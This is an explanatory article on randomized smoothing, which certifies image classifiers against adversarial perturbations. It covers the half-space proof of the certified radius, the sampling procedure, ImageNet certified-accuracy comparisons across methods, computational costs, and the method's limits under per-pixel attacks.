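Training on noise does little to protect a network against attack. But if a network classifies noisy images well, a developer can use it to build a second classifier that has a mathematical guarantee against attack. The second classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and answers with the most common label. This method is called randomized smoothing, and it calls the original network the base classifier and the second classifier the smoothed classifier.

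Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for such a vote, using tools from data privacy theory. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest guarantee possible from the vote shares alone.

### Why small error sets lose the vote

The ideal vote counts every possible noisy copy, weighted by its probability, so errors on a set of zero measure don't affect the result. The rational-number classifier misclassifies 3.1416, but the vote classifies it correctly, because noisy copies of 3.1416 are irrational with probability 1 and more than half of them are positive.

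Errors with a small positive measure hardly change the vote. If the noise error rate is μ, the correct label gets a share 1 − μ of the votes, and it wins whenever μ is below one half. Even a wide misclassified region can have almost no effect. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25, the noise vector has a length of about 13.9. Suppose the base classifier is wrong everywhere within a distance of 10 from the image and right everywhere else. Fewer than one noisy copy in 10¹⁰⁰ lands in that ball, so the vote is right about an image that the base classifier gets wrong.

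### Why a half-space is the worst case

When an attacker moves the image from x to x + v, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if v is short compared with σ, so most of the votes should stay the same. The proof bounds how many votes the winning label can lose.

Let A be the region where the base classifier gives the winning label, and let p be its share of the cloud around x. The proof assumes nothing else about A, so it has to allow for the region that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. At any point z, the density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is

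exp[v·(z − x)/σ² − |v|²/(2σ²)]

where |v| is the length of the attack. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v, and it rises in that direction. The worst region must hold a share p of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. It therefore takes the points with the lowest ratios, starting with those farthest back, until it has a share p. The result is a half-space with its boundary at right angles to v. Any other region with the same share swaps some of these points for points with higher ratios, and so keeps more votes.

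The boundary of this half-space lies σΦ⁻¹(p) in front of x. The attack brings the image closer to it by |v|, and the label's share of the vote falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |v|/σ)

The label keeps its majority as long as |v| is less than the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies get the same label. Then R = 0.58. An attack of length 0.3 can cut the share to 87% at worst, so the label doesn't change.

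With μ = 1 − p, this is the half-space formula Ford and colleagues use for the distance to the base classifier's nearest error. The certified radius R applies to the vote instead, and it holds for a boundary of any shape. Cohen and colleagues show that if the boundary is flat, the vote and the base classifier agree everywhere and R is the exact distance to the boundary. With other boundaries, the vote may withstand attacks larger than R, but this can't be proved from p alone, because the vote for a flat boundary with the same p would fail just beyond R.

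Averaging also limits how steeply a classifier's output can change. When transformed by Φ⁻¹, a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, no matter how steeply the base network's scores change.

The theorem guarantees that the label stays the same, which helps only if the label was right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and with a certified radius at least that large.

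### From a count of votes to a radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the bound in place of p. Otherwise, give no answer.

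The second step needs new copies because the candidate may have won the first round partly by luck. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.25, the lower bound on the true share is about 98.9% and the radius is 0.57, almost the same as if the true share were exactly 99%.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all N copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/N), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. For N = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and

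R = σΦ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ

This is the largest radius the procedure can return, even for a base classifier that gives the same label everywhere. The limit rises slowly with the number of samples, from 3.2σ with 10,000 to 4.3σ with a million. Cohen and colleagues say that 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but the formula gives about 218,000.

The certificate can also be wrong. Up to 0.1% of the time, an unlucky draw of noise makes the lower bound too high, and the procedure may then return a radius within which an attack can change the vote. Across 50,000 images, that could mean as many as 50 wrong certificates on average. A developer can cut this risk to one in a million, which lowers the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

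### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the base classifier usually classifies noisy images correctly. A network trained only on clean images rarely does. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on images with added noise, and in 2019 they certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. An attack of length 1.0, twice that radius, could change one colour value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255.

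Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided special training by removing the noise before classifying the image. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to recover pictures from Gaussian noise, followed by an ordinary classifier. The two networks together count as one base classifier in the proof, so the guarantee still holds. Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but a single step worked better here and was much faster. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original picture. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that the randomness of extra steps lowers accuracy on clean images.

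Denoising doesn't restore the original exactly, so the classifier may misclassify the slightly altered picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that caused errors in the denoiser and classifier, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass.

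| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 100 |

Each figure comes from the best σ for that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row.

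The last row has the highest figures, but its 74% was measured on only 100 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 82%. It could easily be no better than the 71.1% from 2022. The gain at radius 3.0, from 13.1% to 29%, is too large for the small sample to explain. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) had already reached 71.9% at radius 0.5 and 39.4% at radius 2.0.

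The quality of the two networks also affects the results. When Lei and colleagues reran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier, it certified 61.0% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%, so network size may explain part of the difference between rows.

### Does certification need exponentially many samples?

Sutton and colleagues argue that methods that certify robustness with random noise may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. They base this argument on their bound for flat boundaries. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5 from the boundary, for example, noise from a ball of radius 2.5 crosses it at most 3 times in 10²⁸ draws.

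Random noise is an unreliable way to look for the base classifier's errors, but randomized smoothing doesn't have to find them. It only has to estimate the winning label's share of the vote, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the number of samples, not on the dimension. The base classifier may well have an error near the image that no sample hits. But the smoothed classifier adds its noise after the attacker has chosen a disturbance, so if the error is a thin layer or a small pocket, nearly every noisy copy lands outside it and the vote stays correct.

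A flat boundary is a harder test because the vote actually changes at a distance of 0.5. Noise of length 2.5 has a σ of about 0.045 in 3,072 dimensions. If all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is 3.8 × 0.045 ≈ 0.17, which is a correct but weak guarantee. Extending it to 0.5, or 11σ, would take about 10²⁹ samples, so noise this short does require exponentially many samples.

Larger noise fixes this. At σ = 0.25, the boundary is only 2σ away, so 2.3% of noisy copies cross it, regardless of the number of dimensions. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius is about 0.49, almost the full distance of 0.5.

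Sutton and colleagues keep the length of the noise fixed as the dimension grows, but they also point out that Gaussian noise behaves like noise from a ball whose radius grows in proportion to √n. Their objection therefore shows that the noise has to be far longer than the attack, not that smoothing needs exponentially many samples. To certify a radius of up to 1.9 on ImageNet, the base classifier has to recognise pictures under noise with σ = 0.5, whose length is about 194.

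The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier's vote over noisy copies of the input. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but then uses the base classifier alone, because it is faster, has no guarantee.

### Accuracy lost to the noise

A larger σ allows larger certified radii, but the added noise obscures more of the image. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 as the best setting for a radius of 2.0, but the number of noise samples they used limits the certified radius at that setting to 1.9. The 19% certified at radius 2.0 must therefore come from σ = 1.0, where clean accuracy was 44%.

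In principle, smoothing can ruin a perfect classifier. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) describes two classes that fill two discs of radius 1 in the plane. The base classifier answers "left" inside the left disc and "right" everywhere else, so it makes no mistakes on real data. With σ = 1.5, only about 20% of the noisy copies of the left disc's centre stay inside that disc. The vote is "right" for every input, so half of the answers are wrong.

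In 3,072 dimensions, the same thing happens to a ball of radius 1 at a σ of only about 0.02. Głuch and Urbanke show that counting only the noisy copies that resemble real data doesn't always prevent this. They construct a task where the base classifier's error rate shrinks exponentially with the dimension, but the error rate of such a vote doesn't shrink. Noise augmentation helps in practice because it trains the base classifier to label points in the space between real images.

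Higher resolution makes noise easier to tolerate. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can therefore tolerate a larger σ, which gives a larger radius. But an attack that changes each pixel by the same amount as in the smaller image also has four times the ℓ2 norm, so the protection per pixel stays about the same.

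The best σ also differs from image to image. Choosing it separately for each input can break the guarantee, because an attacker who moves the image might change the choice. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the guarantee survives if σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and a second to choose the label, and certify both. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the chances of a wrong certificate add up. On CIFAR-10 this gave good results at both small and large radii, with about 60% more computation per answer.

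### The computation behind each answer

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that speed, the 50,000 images of the standard ImageNet test would take over 1,500 hours. Denoising usually adds more time. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 25.6 minutes per image for a diffusion-based method, compared with 3.0 minutes for plain smoothing. The single-pass network of Lei and colleagues is much faster. A smaller version took 6 seconds with 10,000 samples and certified 62.6% of images at radius 0.5.

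Predicting a label without a radius takes far less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image and got 65% of ImageNet images right at σ = 0.25. The procedure gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close, but this fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can move an image to where the vote is almost tied, so that the system often gives no answer even though the image has moved less than the true radius.

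Several recent methods try to avoid the sampling. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass. They then compare its predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of images to set a safety margin, which they subtract from every later prediction. Certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 images the method has saved as much computation as its training used.

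This guarantee is weaker in two ways. It holds with high probability for an image drawn from the same source as the calibration images, not for every image someone might submit. It also guarantees only that the full vote is constant around the image, whereas the system answers with the second network. If the attacker alters the image before the system receives it, that network must classify an input that the calibration doesn't cover. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that require less computation, with guarantees that hold on average over inputs.

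*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula and reports certification up to 494 times as fast on small devices. The formula treats part of the network as linear around the image. Such approximations work best for small disturbances, but the noise vectors used in smoothing are long, so the reliability of the radius depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

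A developer can also avoid noise by limiting the steepness of the network itself. If the score of a two-class network never changes by more than the distance the input moves, a score of 0.5 guarantees the classification within a radius of 0.5. Computing this guarantee takes one pass through the network, and an unlucky sample can't make it wrong. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of the same type.

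### Weak guarantees against many tiny changes

The certified region is a ball in Euclidean distance. An attacker who may change every coordinate by ε can move the image a distance of ε√n, so a certified radius R covers such an attacker only up to

ε = R/√n

For a CIFAR-10 image, R = 1.0 covers changes of 4.6/255 per coordinate. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 coordinates, it covers only 0.66/255, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

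Covering the common limit of 8/255 in this way requires a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Since 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the noise in each colour value would then have a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to full brightness.
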